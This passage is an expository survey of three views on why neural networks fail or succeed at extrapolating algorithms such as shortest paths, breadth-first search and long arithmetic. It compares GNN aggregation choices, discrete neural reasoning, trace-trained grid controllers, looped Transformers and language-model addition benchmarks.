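Inside the training range, the networks with sums were off by only about 6%. They had learned substitutes for the missing operation that worked on graphs like those in training. For maximum degree, the likely substitute is the number of edges. Among random graphs of similar size, those with more edges tend to have a higher maximum degree, but the relationship changes with size. Doubling the number of nodes at the same density roughly doubles the maximum degree but quadruples the number of edges.

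The sum readout did even worse in the appendix results, which are broken down by training family. Its error was at least 78.3% for all eight families and reached 3,099.6% when the training graphs were trees, where the maximum readout had an error of 0.0%. A tree of 30 nodes has a total degree of 58, while a random graph of 75 nodes with half the possible edges has a total degree of about 2,775, far larger than any the final MLP received in training.

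Xu and colleagues also gave each node three random numbers unrelated to its degree, and in one test doubled their range. Networks with maximum readout learned to ignore these numbers if the training graphs were varied enough, with errors of 0.1% to 0.3% after training on trees, complete graphs, dense random graphs or random graphs of mixed density.

The network can get zero error on shortest paths even if some messages are quite wrong, because a message that loses the comparison doesn't change the answer as long as it stays larger than the winning one. Shortest routes also tend to avoid the roads that are longer than any in training, particularly in dense test graphs with many alternatives. The experiment is good evidence that minimum aggregation beats sum aggregation under these shifts, but weaker evidence that the MLPs learned to add large numbers accurately. The result also depended on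 the training graphs, since the same network had an error of 33.6% after training on chains alone.

### The wider case and its cost

Xu and colleagues argue that the hypothesis also explains successes outside graph algorithms. Neural arithmetic units, such as those of Trask and colleagues, can multiply because they build in logarithms and exponentials. Since log(ab) = log a + log b, a network that takes logarithms first and exponentials afterwards only has to learn a sum. Neural symbolic programs go further and contain a library of ready-made operations, and the trained parts choose among them.

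The nonlinearity can also go into the inputs. The designer splits the target f into g ∘ h, where h is a fixed transformation of the input and g is simple enough for the network to extrapolate. In a physics experiment, Xu and colleagues put gravity's inverse-cube and product terms into the input features of a GNN, and its errors on unseen distances and masses fell. An example from the 2019 paper shows the mechanism on test data similar to the training data. The network had to find the difference in value between the most and least valuable of a set of treasures. A plain MLP had a test accuracy of 9%, but it was perfect once the researchers sorted the treasures by value. Sorting did all the comparisons, so the network only had to subtract the first value from the last, which is linear.

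The transformation h does not have to be designed by hand. Xu and colleagues suggest that pretraining on large amounts of unlabelled data, as with the language model BERT, can supply useful representations outside the range of the labelled examples. They did not test this, and most of the other cases they cite are successes already reported by other researchers. Explaining known results is weaker evidence than predicting new ones, so the main support for the hypothesis comes from Theorem 3 and the experiments with maximum degree, shortest paths and gravity.

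Xu and colleagues acknowledge the main drawback, which is that choosing the right nonlinearity often takes expertise in the task or a search through many candidate models. An extreme case in the 2019 paper is the subset-sum problem, where the network has to determine whether any subset of the given numbers adds up to zero. GNNs failed on it. Xu and colleagues then built a network that lists every subset, passes each through a trained module and takes the maximum of the results. It reached 98% accuracy, but the module only had to check whether one subset added up to zero. The designers supplied the search over subsets, which is the hard part of the problem and covers more than a million subsets for 20 numbers.

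One objection to this approach is that a designer who knows which operation a task needs, and where, already knows most of the algorithm. This is true of Bellman-Ford with given road lengths, where the only step left to learn is addition. The approach is more useful when the structure is known but some step is not, as in the shortest-path game with unknown travel costs. The designer can then build in the minimum and let the network learn the costs from examples. But if the unknown cost rule is nonlinear, the MLP has to learn a nonlinear step, and the hypothesis no longer gives any reason to expect accurate results outside the training range.

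## Second view: the computation must be exact at every step

On the second view, a network extrapolates reliably only if it computes each operation exactly. Training usually gets close to the right weights without reaching them, so even the linear steps that Xu and colleagues leave to training can be slightly wrong. A module that has nearly learned to add makes errors too small to notice on the training data, but these errors grow with the size of the numbers and the number of rounds.

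### How a small error grows

Suppose the MLP in a shortest-path GNN returns 1.001 · (d + w) instead of d + w, where d is the distance to a neighbour and w the length of the road from there. On a single road, the answer is 0.1% too long. Over several rounds the percentage grows, because each round stretches the distance it receives from the round before. Along a chain of towns one unit apart, the network would return these distances:

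| Roads in the chain | True distance | Network's distance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3.006 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 10 | 10.06 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 100 | 105.2 | 5.2% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,718.6 | 72% |

A network that must output the shortest route can fail much earlier. If an extra road of length 104 joins the two ends of the 100-road chain, the network estimates the road's length as 104.1 and the chain's as 105.2. It therefore picks the road, although the chain is shorter by 4.

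Xu and colleagues' shortest-path experiment was too short to reveal this kind of error. It used three rounds and reported MAPE to one decimal place. A slope 0.02% too steep would cause an error of about 0.04% after three equal roads, which rounds to the reported 0.0. After a thousand equal roads, the error would be about 11%.

Rocha and colleagues derive a general bound for modules that run one after another. Let module k be wrong by at most ε_k, and let the correct version of module k magnify an error in its input by at most a factor L_k. Then

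final error ≤ ε₁·L₂·L₃·…·Lₙ + ε₂·L₃·…·Lₙ + … + εₙ

If twenty modules each have an error of 0.0001, the bound is 0.002 when every L is 1, 0.66 when every L is 1.5, and 105 when every L is 2. If every module is exact (ε = 0), the bound is zero for any values of L.

Errors can cancel, so a real network may do much better than the bound. Shortest paths are also a mild case, since adding a road length or taking a minimum never widens the gap between a right and a wrong distance, so L is 1. The errors in the table still grow faster than the route because the error from a wrong slope in each round rises with the distance, so ε isn't fixed.

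### Exactness is not the same as discreteness

Rocha and colleagues express this concern as a criterion they call exactness at inference. Under it, a system generalizes to an input outside its training data only if the representation it uses on that input is structurally equivalent to the mechanism that generated the data. This means that the representation's parts, and the ways of combining them, correspond to those of the mechanism, so the two agree on every admissible input by construction. Code that computes x · x meets the criterion for squaring, apart from rounding, but a ReLU network fitted to x² does not, however small its error between −3 and 3.

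An exact computation can have continuous outputs. If the chance of rain is 0.3, and a train is late with probability 0.5 in rain and 0.1 otherwise, then the chance of a late train is 0.3 · 0.5 + 0.7 · 0.1 = 0.22. The formula is exact for any probabilities, and its result can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Discrete outputs also don't make a computation exact. An image classifier that answers only "cat" or "dog" learned the boundary between the two answers in training, and rounding its output doesn't move that boundary.

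The computation must be exact only when the system makes a prediction, so training can be approximate. Rocha and colleagues give the example of a system by Evans and Grefenstette that uses gradient descent to choose among logical rules, then writes out the chosen rule and discards the network. After training on the integers from 0 to 6, the system produced a program that worked on integers of any size.

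Rocha and colleagues say the criterion is not a theorem, but argue that it fits the known successes and failures better than explanations based on architecture, capacity or the amount of data.

### Following the path from input to output

Almost every modern network contains an MLP, yet some of these networks still extrapolate in certain respects. Rocha and colleagues explain this with a propagation rule, under which a computed quantity inherits the limits of every fitted component on its path from the input, and of no others. A component is fitted if its behaviour comes from matching examples.

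They tested the rule on an inverse-square law in the plane, where the target depends only on the distance r from the origin. One group of networks computed r exactly and then fitted a function of r. At angles absent from training, their error was 0.046, against 0.049 on familiar inputs, because computing r removes the angle. At unseen distances their error was 4.88, about twice the 2.42 of ordinary networks, because they had to extrapolate the fitted function of r, and building in the correct symmetry did not help with that.

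Xu and colleagues' shortest-path network only partly satisfies the rule. It computes the minimum exactly on any graph, but every distance passes through the MLP in every round, so the answer depends each time on how well the MLP has learned to add.

### Which distant questions the data can answer

Rocha and colleagues also argue that only a model with an exact rule can identify which questions its training data are sufficient to answer. Their test function is the radial chirp f(x, y) = sin(x² + y²), whose ripples get closer together further from the origin. They trained on 1,200 points at distances between 1 and 2.2 from the origin and tested on points between 2.2 and 4.

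The function depends only on u = x² + y² and repeats every 2π (about 6.28) in u. The training points cover values of u from 1 to 4.84. At distance 3 from the origin, u is 9, and 9 − 6.28 = 2.72 lies inside the training range, so anyone who knows the period can find the answer in the training data. At distance 2.5, u is 6.25, which doesn't differ from any training value by a multiple of 2π, even though this query is closer to the data.

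Across all queries, u ranges from 4.84 to 16. The repeated copies of the training range cover 7.28 to 11.12 and 13.57 to 16, which is 56.2% of the full interval. Of the queries that Rocha and colleagues sampled, 56.3% fell in the covered parts.

A search through formulas built from a fixed set of operations recovered sin(x² + y²) from the training points, and its error on those 56.3% of queries was about 10⁻¹⁶. An ensemble of six neural networks had an error of 4.43 on the same queries, even though the function's values stay between −1 and 1. The networks disagreed with one another by only about a quarter of that error, so their disagreement understated how wrong they were. A detector that flags inputs far from the training data did no better, because it flagged every query, and the queries whose answers the data determine were on average farther away than the rest.

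The search could find the formula only because the sine was among its operations. When Rocha and colleagues removed it, the search returned a wrong formula, though its poor fit to the training data revealed the error. The 56.3% also depends on the assumption that the function repeats, which no finite set of points can establish. Rocha and colleagues accept this and hold that what the data determine always depends on the class of rules considered, but someone still has to choose that class.

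### Networks that nearly learned to add

Three years earlier, Klindt (2023), in *Controlling Neural Network Smoothness for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, had looked at the simplest algorithmic task available, the addition of real numbers. A two-layer network can add exactly in many ways. With ReLU units, two of them are enough, since

a + b = max(0, a + b) − max(0, −(a + b))

Klindt's trained two-layer networks did not recover the rule. They made errors inside the training region, larger errors in gaps the training region enclosed, and the largest errors beyond it. Wider networks still made errors, which formed complicated patterns.

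Klindt reproduced this behaviour with Gaussian process regression, which predicts by weighting training examples according to how near they are. Shortening the distance over which an example has influence made the errors worse in the same order. The spread of the weights plays a similar role in neural networks, so Klindt suggested adjusting it to get smoother functions, as a partial remedy.

Neither view described so far easily explains this result. Addition is linear, but the convergence in Theorem 2 of Xu and colleagues allows some error after any finite number of examples. On Rocha and colleagues' account, a ReLU network should extrapolate addition because it can represent addition exactly and addition has no kinks for the training data to miss. A network can therefore have the right form and still learn slightly wrong weights.

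Later theoretical work gives conditions under which training does reach the exact rule. *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* proves that a large enough ensemble of infinitely wide two-layer networks learns, with high probability, to add and multiply binary numbers exactly. Binary inputs contain only zeros and ones, so larger numbers introduce no unfamiliar values. *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) extends such proofs to GNNs, though a GNN with a fixed number of features per node can only process graphs correctly up to a certain size.

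### Discrete neural algorithmic reasoning

Gleb Rodionov and Liudmila Prokhorenkova of Yandex Research concluded from Klindt's study that the network should not have to learn arithmetic. In their discrete neural algorithmic reasoning (DNAR), every node and edge has a state from a short fixed list, and numbers such as distances are stored separately. For breadth-first search, a node's state records whether it has been discovered, and an edge's state records whether it points to a node's parent.

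One round of the network has five steps.

1. Each node scores its neighbours, using only the states of the nodes and edges involved. The network also flags the edge with the smallest (or largest) number, and the flag serves to break ties between neighbours whose states are equally important.
2. The node takes a message from the neighbour with the highest score and ignores all the others.
3. An MLP combines the message with the node's own state, and another MLP updates the edges.
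4. The network replaces each result with one of the states on the list.
5. The new states determine what happens to the stored numbers.

The second step is hard attention. In ordinary attention, a node receives a weighted average of its neighbours' messages, with weights that depend on the neighbours' scores. Suppose the relevant neighbour scores 3 points higher than every other. Among 4 neighbours it gets 87% of the weight, but among 100 it gets only 17%, so even if a network worked on small graphs, its nodes receive mostly irrelevant messages on large ones. Hard attention gives the relevant neighbour all the weight in both cases.

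For the fifth step, let s[i] be the number stored at node i and s[ij] the number stored on the edge from i to j. The network updates them by

new s[i] = inc(i) + keep(i) · s[i] + sum over neighbours j of push(ji) · s[ji]

new s[ij] = inc(ij) + keep(ij) · s[ij] + push(i) · s[i]

The network sets each inc, keep and push to 0 or 1 based on the state of the node or edge. A number can therefore increase by one, stay the same, or move along an edge and combine with the number there.

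In the four-town example, the switches could find the shortest route this way. Once A has its distance of 1, it pushes that number onto its outgoing edges, so the edge to B holds 2 + 1 = 3 and the edge to T holds 5 + 1 = 6. B compares the 4 on its edge from S with the 3 on its edge from A, selects the edge from A, and receives the 3. B then pushes the 3 onto its edge to T, which now holds 1 + 3 = 4, and T selects the 4 over the 6. The switches would do the same if the roads were ten thousand times longer, and no weight could be 1.001 when it should be 1.

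Hard choices provide no useful gradient, so they start soft and gradually harden during training, and at test time the network takes the best option. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova train with hints, which give the correct states and numbers after each step. During training, the network starts each step from the true intermediate state. This is safe because a correct prediction, once rounded, is identical to the true state. The hints don't include which neighbour to select or which switches to use, so the network has to learn those.

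### Training on 16 nodes and testing on 1,600

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained on random graphs of at most 16 nodes and tested on the SALSA-CLRS benchmark. They compared DNAR with two GNNs that use continuous states, GIN and the Pointer Graph Network (PGN). These are the results for shortest paths, averaged over five training runs, with whole graphs counted as correct only if every node is right:

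| Nodes | GIN: nodes right | GIN: whole graphs right | PGN: nodes right | PGN: whole graphs right | DNAR: both measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 95.2% | 49.8% | 99.3% | 89.5% | 100% |
| 80 | 62.4% | 0.0% | 94.2% | 3.3% | 100% |
| 160 | 53.3% | 0.0% | 92.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 1,600 | 36.9% | 0.0% | 84.5% | 0.0% | 100% |

DNAR also scored 100% at every size on the other five tasks, which included depth-first search and minimum spanning trees. A single network trained on all six tasks together did the same.

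When Rodionov and Prokhorenkova removed the rounding to a fixed list of states and kept the rest of the design, the network did no better than the two baselines on any task. This is good evidence that rounding matters, but it does not show that rounding is enough. They did not try the opposite, a version that rounds the numbers along with everything else, because a short list of states cannot hold arbitrary distances.

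The strongest evidence for exactness comes from inspecting the trained network. Each node receives one message, and its next state depends only on its current state and that message. Breadth-first search has two node states and two edge states, so there are at most eight combinations of receiver, sender and edge to check. An undiscovered node must also always select a discovered neighbour over an undiscovered one, and the flag must raise the score for every pair of states. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova ran these checks on their trained models and found every transition correct. This guarantees correct execution on graphs of any size, which testing on sample graphs cannot do.

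The propagation rule does not exclude this network, even though fitted MLPs lie on every path from input to output. Those MLPs only ever receive a few possible inputs, so one can check them all. A fitted component that is right on its entire domain computes the rule it was trained to fit. Rounding cannot help an image classifier in this way, because its possible inputs are far too many to list.

### Are discrete states necessary?

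Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026), in *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*, studied what can go wrong when a network runs breadth-first search with a continuous hidden state. They trained the network on 6,000 graphs of at most 16 nodes, nearly all at most five steps deep. The test graphs included chains of 64 tightly connected groups, with 1,024 nodes in all.

In 6 of 23 training runs, the network reproduced every hint on every training graph but failed on the long chains. It followed the search correctly for some steps, then suddenly marked nodes as reached before the search got to them. The cause was each node's number of neighbours, an input that breadth-first search does not need. This number was higher on the chains than for almost any training node, and it moved the hidden state a little further towards "reached" at every step. Resetting the hidden state every four steps fixed five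 of the six networks.

This supports the second view, because a network that fitted all its training data perfectly still had not learned the rule. But the same study is evidence that exact computation at every step is not strictly necessary. When Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi left out the neighbour count, or added 200 dense graphs to the training set, all 23 runs got every test graph right, even though the network still had a continuous hidden state.

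This counterexample is limited because the network was partly discrete: it rounded its record of which nodes it had reached to 0 or 1 in every round. A perfect test score is also weaker evidence than an exhaustive check. Rocha and colleagues would not count the result as a refutation either. They ask for a fitted system that exactly matches a target that is not piecewise linear, on adversarially chosen inputs. Breadth-first search spreads by taking a maximum, which is piecewise linear.

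### What the designer still supplies

A defender of the first view can reply that DNAR follows Xu and colleagues' recipe more closely than their own networks did. Its designers built in the addition and, through the flag for the best edge, the minimum. They also built in the rounding, which is one more nonlinear operation. On this account, DNAR's success shows how far a network can get when its designers build in the task's operations, and the network becomes exact when they build in all of them.

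This reply is strong, and Rocha and colleagues concede much of it. In every successful case they examine, a person built the exact structure into the system in advance, whether a symmetry, a memory or a conservation law. They regard this as the main limit of current architectures. The two views still differ about the linear steps. Xu and colleagues would let an MLP learn the addition, while Rodionov and Prokhorenkova let the network control only when to add. This difference hardly matters over three rounds, but over a thousand it can determine whether any answer is right.

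Taking the arithmetic out of the network also limits what it can express. A node that takes input from a single neighbour cannot average all its neighbours in one step, so some of the algorithms in CLRS-30 would need additional mechanisms. The three switches cannot multiply two stored numbers, so the network cannot compute a physical law such as gravity unless the designer adds another operation. The length of the true algorithm's run sets the number of rounds, so the network does not determine when to stop. The check by enumeration certifies only the trained network it was run on, and another training run may produce a network that fails it.

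The method's most demanding requirement is its hints, which record every intermediate state of the algorithm, so only someone who already has the algorithm can write them. Without hints, the network never reached a perfect validation score, even on breadth-first search. When Mylonas and Spyropoulos adapted the method to insertion sort, the usual hints were not enough, and the network needed an extra training signal to learn the task at all.

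## Third view: a general network can learn the rule from the right training signal

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova built addition into their network because networks tend to learn it only approximately. On the third view, this was unnecessary because a network can learn addition and other procedures exactly if its training data record how an expert works through the task and it has somewhere to write intermediate results.

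The case for this view starts from long addition on paper. Each column contains two digits and perhaps a carry, so there are only 200 possible columns (10 × 10 × 2), however long the sum is. A network that works through one column at a time never receives an unfamiliar number, so it doesn't matter that ReLU networks extrapolate linearly outside their training range. A longer sum only requires the network to repeat familiar steps more times.

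A network with a workspace could also use the same parts for different tasks and learn the differences from data. A designer who follows the first view has to start again with each new task, because a choice such as minimum aggregation helps with shortest paths but not with multiplication.

### What inputs and answers leave open

In 1967 E. Mark Gold gave a mathematical reason to doubt that inputs and answers alone are enough to learn a rule. In his setting, a learner receives examples of an unknown function one at a time, and every possible input eventually appears. After each example, the learner guesses a program for the function. It succeeds if it eventually settles on a correct program and never changes it. Gold proved that no learning algorithm succeeds for every computable function.

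For any given learner, the proof constructs a function that it cannot learn. The function's values are all 0 or 1, and the learner sees them in order. When the learner's current guess is the program p, the remaining values could all be 0, or they could all be 1. These are two different computable functions, so a learner that can learn both has to end with a different program for each, and at least one of those programs is not p. Some run of 0s or 1s must therefore make the learner change its guess. The proof adds that run to the function and repeats the step for each new guess. The resulting function is computable, because simulating the learner gives its values, but the learner never stops changing its guess.

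Gold's theorem limits any single method meant to learn every computable function, a far larger class than arithmetic. Papazov and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning Algorithms in the Limit*, prove that input-output pairs are enough if the learner knows, for example, that the function takes only polynomial time to compute, because it can then try candidate programs from the smallest upwards until one fits. If each pair also comes with a rough upper bound on the number of steps behind the answer, the learner can learn any computable function. Addition and multiplication take polynomial time, so Gold's theorem cannot explain why Transformers fail to learn them from pairs, and Papazov and colleagues acknowledge that it does not rule out learning a particular arithmetic algorithm. The search through programs is too slow to be practical, since its running time grows faster than exponentially with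 the size of the program.

Papazov and Flammarion then considered a learner that can watch the computation. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has a finite list of internal states and a head that moves along a tape. At each step it reads a symbol, writes a symbol and moves. The learner sees every read, write and move but never the internal state, so it only has to learn a finite machine that turns the sequence of symbols read into a sequence of actions. Papazov and Flammarion proved that such records make every computable function learnable in Gold's sense. They also proved that no learning algorithm has a computable bound on how much data it needs, even for programs that run in time proportional to the length of the input, so the records don't guarantee that any particular training set is enough.

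### A controller on a grid

Papazov and colleagues turned this idea into a network that ordinary gradient descent can train. Its workspace is an unbounded two-dimensional grid, and each cell holds one symbol from a short list. For decimal addition, the list contains the ten digits, the plus sign and a blank. At each step, the controller reads the symbol in its current cell, writes a symbol in its place, and either moves one cell left, right, up or down or stops.

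The controller's memory is a list of d numbers, h. If x is the symbol it reads at step t, then

h[t] = A[x] · h[t−1]

write scores = B[x] · h[t−1]

move scores = C[x] · h[t−1]

The controller has separate matrices A, B and C for each symbol, and training sets their entries and the starting value of h. Using argmax, it writes the symbol with the highest write score and makes the move with the highest move score. It has no ReLU or other activation function.

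A simple task shows how matrices can carry out a procedure. To add 1 to a binary number, start at the rightmost digit with a carry and follow these rules:

| Symbol read | With a carry | Without a carry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | write 1, go left, drop the carry | write 0, go left |
| 1 | write 0, go left, keep the carry | write 1, go left |
| blank | write 1, stop | leave blank, stop |

On 1011 the rules produce 0, 0, 1 and 1 from right to left, which makes 1100 (11 + 1 = 12). If h is (1, 0) with a carry and (0, 1) without one, then A[1] leaves h unchanged and A[0] sets it to (0, 1). These six rules work for a number of any length. Papazov and colleagues prove that a controller with d numbers in its memory can exactly reproduce any finite machine with d states.

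For each task they wrote an expert program, ran it on short inputs and recorded its reads, writes and moves. The records left out the expert's internal states, so unlike DNAR's hints, they did not show whether there was a carry. The controller learned to predict the expert's next write and move. Its memory usually held as many numbers as the expert had states, 11 for binary addition and 108 for decimal multiplication. Binary addition also worked with 8, 14 or 17 numbers, but not with 5.

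### From three digits to five thousand

Papazov and colleagues tried nine training schedules for each arithmetic task. To pass at a given length, a controller had to match the expert's every action on ten random pairs of numbers and on all pairs in which each number repeats a single digit.

| Task | Recorded runs | Longest number in training | Longest number tested | Schedules that passed there |
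|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 25 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits | 5 of 9 |
| Decimal addition | 250 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits | 5 of 9 |
| Binary multiplication | 100 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits | 3 of 9 |
| Decimal multiplication | 10,000 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits | 2 of 9 |

Testing stopped at the limits of 5,000 and 1,000 digits. Adding two 5,000-digit numbers made of 9s took 50,070,010 steps, and a single wrong write or move would have counted as a failure.

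Under the second view, a calculation this long should magnify any small error in the weights until it changes the answer. Two features of the design limit the effect of such errors. The controller writes whole symbols, so the grid's contents cannot drift. Its scores are also proportional to its memory h, so if h shrinks or grows by a common factor, the highest score remains the highest. Errors that change the proportions within h could still build up, but in the successful runs they evidently stayed small enough not to change the answer.

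Papazov and colleagues repeated the binary tasks with two standard recurrent networks, a plain RNN and a GRU, which uses learned gates to control how much of its memory it overwrites. Both reached the same limits from the same number of recorded runs. These results are evidence that the method does not depend on the linear controller, but each comes from one training run with its own settings, so they don't show how often the method works.

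They also trained a universal controller that reads a description of any Turing machine from the grid and carries out its steps. The controller had 4,335 trained parameters and learned from 75 recorded runs of five programs, on inputs of at most five symbols. It then correctly ran ten programs, including five that had not appeared in training, at sizes of up to 500 symbols. The longest run took more than 15 million steps.

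### What the Neural GPU missed

The Neural GPU of Kaiser and Sutskever (2015) had seemed to achieve something similar a decade earlier, with less help. It repeatedly applies one learned update rule to all the cells of its memory. It was trained on about 200,000 pairs of inputs and answers for each of binary addition and multiplication, with numbers of up to 20 bits, and then gave correct answers for random 2,000-bit numbers.

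In 2016 Price, Zaremba and Sutskever found that the Neural GPU failed on inputs with long carries and on highly regular inputs. Success also depended on the random seed. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2025), an earlier version of the grid experiments, reports that only a few seeds and settings led to success at 2,000 digits, and that every trained model failed on some symmetric inputs with only a few digits.

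Random tests could not reveal the problem with carries. In binary, a carry passes through a column unchanged only if the column contains a 0 and a 1, which happens half the time. The longest carry in a random 2,000-bit sum therefore travels only about 11 columns. A network that mishandled carries longer than 30 columns would fail fewer than one such test in a million.

This is why Papazov and colleagues added the pairs with repeated digits. All nine schedules for binary addition passed on random numbers of 5,000 digits, but only five also passed on repeated digits. But neither group of tests includes a sum such as 999…9 + 1, in which one carry runs through the whole number. When every column contains the same two digits, either every column produces its own carry or none does.

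### Proofs about extracted controllers

Proofs can close this gap, but Papazov and colleagues show that testing alone cannot, because no general procedure can calculate a length beyond which further tests are unnecessary. They therefore extracted a finite machine from each trained controller and reasoned about that machine.

To do this, they ran the controller on many inputs, recorded the values of h, and treated each group of nearby values as one state. If the groups led to contradictory rules, they halved the distance that counted as close and started again. For a variant of the controller whose memory is a list of probabilities, they instead used further training to push the probabilities towards 0 or 1, then kept only the most likely transition from each state.

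Eight proofs, written by GPT-6 Astra and verified by the researchers, show that the extracted machines behave exactly like the expert on every valid input. They cover universal simulation and all four arithmetic tasks, including inputs such as 999…9 + 1. The proofs apply to the neural networks themselves only if no later run produces a value of h that breaks the extracted rules. The experiments support this condition but do not prove it.

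According to Papazov and colleagues, Cai, Shin and Song had achieved something close to this by 2017. Their network learned to add 5,000-digit numbers from 200 examples of at most three digits, with a proof that it was correct for all inputs. But its training data recorded which subprogram was running and when each one ended. The newer controllers learned more tasks, including full multiplication, from less information.

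The experiments also provide evidence against the simplest version of the third view, that good enough data is sufficient for a network to learn the rule. Papazov and colleagues constructed controllers that reproduce every action of the expert on every binary sum of up to three digits, or every binary product of up to five, but stop too early on longer numbers. Complete data on short inputs therefore cannot distinguish the right rule from these wrong ones. Trained controllers with enough capacity to learn the wrong rules mostly did not learn them, and for both tasks five of the six larger configurations passed at the longest lengths tested. Something about the architecture, the starting weights or gradient descent seems to favor the rule that also works on longer numbers, but Papazov and colleagues do not know what.

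### Running a general network for longer

Another way to let a network do more computation is to repeat part of it. A looped Transformer applies one block of layers many times, so it can run more loops on a harder problem without new weights. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, tested this on graph connectivity, where the network must determine whether a path joins every pair of nodes.

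They trained a simplified block with three loops on graphs made of eight separate chains of 4 nodes, then tested it on graphs made of two separate chains of 16 nodes. With six loops, the network got every pair right. With fewer loops it missed real connections, and with more it predicted false ones.

Their analysis explains why extra loops first help and then hurt. Let P be a matrix that spreads information from each node to its neighbors, and let E be the matrix in which every entry is 1/N, where N is the number of nodes. After t loops, the network's output is

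H[t] = E + γ^((3^t − 1)/2) · (P^(3^t) − E)

Each loop triples the distance that information has traveled. If γ, a factor that depends on the weights, is exactly 1, the output is P^(3^t), and more loops make it more accurate. But after three loops the information has not quite finished spreading, and training can slightly lower the remaining error by making γ a little less than 1. The output then fades towards E as loops are added, and in E every pair of nodes looks equally connected. If γ were 0.999, the part of the output that depends on the graph would keep 99% of its strength after three loops, 69% after six and 4% after eight.

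The result gives the third view limited support. Without a built-in rule for connectivity, the network solved graphs with chains four times longer than those in training. But one learned number was slightly wrong, and looping the block magnified the error, much as a slope of 1.001 would in the shortest-path network. Yang and colleagues show how to choose a safe number of loops from the training distribution, but the safe range is finite for any graph with separate parts. Their theory also assumes that attention omits the usual softmax and that training and test graphs have the same number of nodes.

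Another approach is to extend the training range itself. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (Lee et al., 2025) trains a Transformer on its own answers to problems somewhat harder than its training examples, then repeats the process. Each round requires only a little extrapolation. Wrong answers can enter the training data and be learned in the next round, so success depends on filtering them out.

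### Language models with and without tools

Large language models are the most general networks available, and they can write out intermediate steps in text. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested models from 2025 on adding numbers of 1 to 100 digits, with 100 random pairs at each length. The prompt asked for just the answer. Without tools, every model became much less accurate as the numbers grew, and most already had a noticeable error rate at 20 digits.

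Most of the errors fell into two groups. In some, the model shifted one number sideways relative to the other before adding. In others, it mishandled a close carry by carrying from a column that added up to 9 or failing to carry from one that added up to 10. The two groups accounted for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's.

The carrying errors looked independent of one another. If a model gets each close carry wrong with probability p, it gets a sum with n of them right with probability (1 − p)^n. About 19% of the columns in a random sum are close carries. A model that gets 1% of them wrong has learned the rule for carrying but applies it unreliably, so it would get about 83% of 100-digit sums right but only 15% of 1,000-digit sums.

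Some models do not seem to follow a single procedure. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) uses one formula to describe how a language model's accuracy at addition changes as the numbers get longer. The formula fits two models but not a third, Gemini Pro. It did fit Gemini Pro when the prompt made the model split the numbers into lists of digits and follow fixed steps. Without such a prompt, Gemini Pro may choose different methods for different lengths.

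Newer models do far better. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, compared ten language models on October 31, 2026. Each could use up to 32,768 tokens (pieces of text) for its reasoning and answer, and Mohsenvand mentions no tools. These are the numbers of correct sums out of 20 at the three greatest lengths:

| Model | 100 digits | 300 digits | 1,000 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 18 | 19 |
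| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 19 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 18 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19 | 18 | 2 |

All four models also correctly computed every product of two numbers of up to 20 digits. Eight of Gemini's eleven errors at 1,000 digits came from running out of tokens. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 always finished well within the token limit, so nothing about their wrong answers showed that they were wrong. It is unclear how much of this is extrapolation, since the companies' training data may include long sums.

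The improvement over the 2025 models fits the third view, under which general networks should improve with better training and more room to work, although the two studies used different prompts. The remaining errors fit the second view, since even a model that gets 19 out of 20 sums right does not compute every step exactly.

When a model writes and runs a program, the program does the arithmetic, and the model only has to write it correctly. Bie and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution did not suffer the steep drop in accuracy that the other models did. It usually computed the sum with a short Python script, and its remaining errors occurred when it did not run a script or miscopied the result. Using a script satisfies Rocha and colleagues' criterion for the sum itself, but it gives no evidence that a network can learn to add exactly, because the addition happens outside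 the network.

### A language model that is exact at any length

In Mohsenvand's own system, Sketchpad, the network calculates the digits. It uses Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that takes images and text, with a small set of additional trained weights. A conventional program, the runtime, lays out the problem on a sheet of cells and shows the model a picture of three cells at a time. For addition, these are the two digits of a column and the carry. The model returns the sum digit and the new carry, and the runtime writes them on the sheet. The model then receives the next three cells, with no memory of the previous ones.

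The model trained on all 2,446 possible views across the operations. Before this training, it got 12 right. Mohsenvand proved in the proof-checking language Lean that a system of this kind is exact on inputs of every length if and only if it is exact on the views that can occur. He then checked the model on all 2,446 views, using the laptop that runs it. Sketchpad solved all 220 problems in the comparison, including the 1,000-digit sums.

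The training range thus covers every step the system will ever take, and only the number of steps is new. Mohsenvand also proved that without this restriction, when each step can read the earlier steps, as when a language model reasons in text, no finite set of tests can guarantee correct answers at all lengths. A model might pass every test and still go wrong once the text becomes longer than any in the tests.

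But Sketchpad's model has less to learn than Papazov and colleagues' controllers. The runtime sets where the model looks next and controls the outer steps of division and square roots. The model learned the tables and some control signals, while the grid controllers also had to learn where to go and when to stop.

### How much structure the designers supplied

Defenders of the first view can reply that these successes also depend on built-in structure. In the grid experiments, numbers arrive as separate digits, each with its own matrices, so the controller never processes a large quantity. The head moves one cell at a time, so the distance between two steps does not depend on the number's length. Argmax is a comparison, a nonlinear operation that removes small errors before they reach the grid. The trained parts are matrices, which compute only weighted sums. Xu and colleagues state their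 condition for MLPs, but the controller has the property they describe, since suitable linear steps would make it exact.

The layout of the digits can matter as much as the network. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) describes a 321-parameter multiplier that is exact on numbers 683 times longer than those in training. The digits are arranged so that every step involves only neighboring cells. The paper attributes the distant dependencies that make multiplication look hard to the usual layout rather than to multiplication itself.

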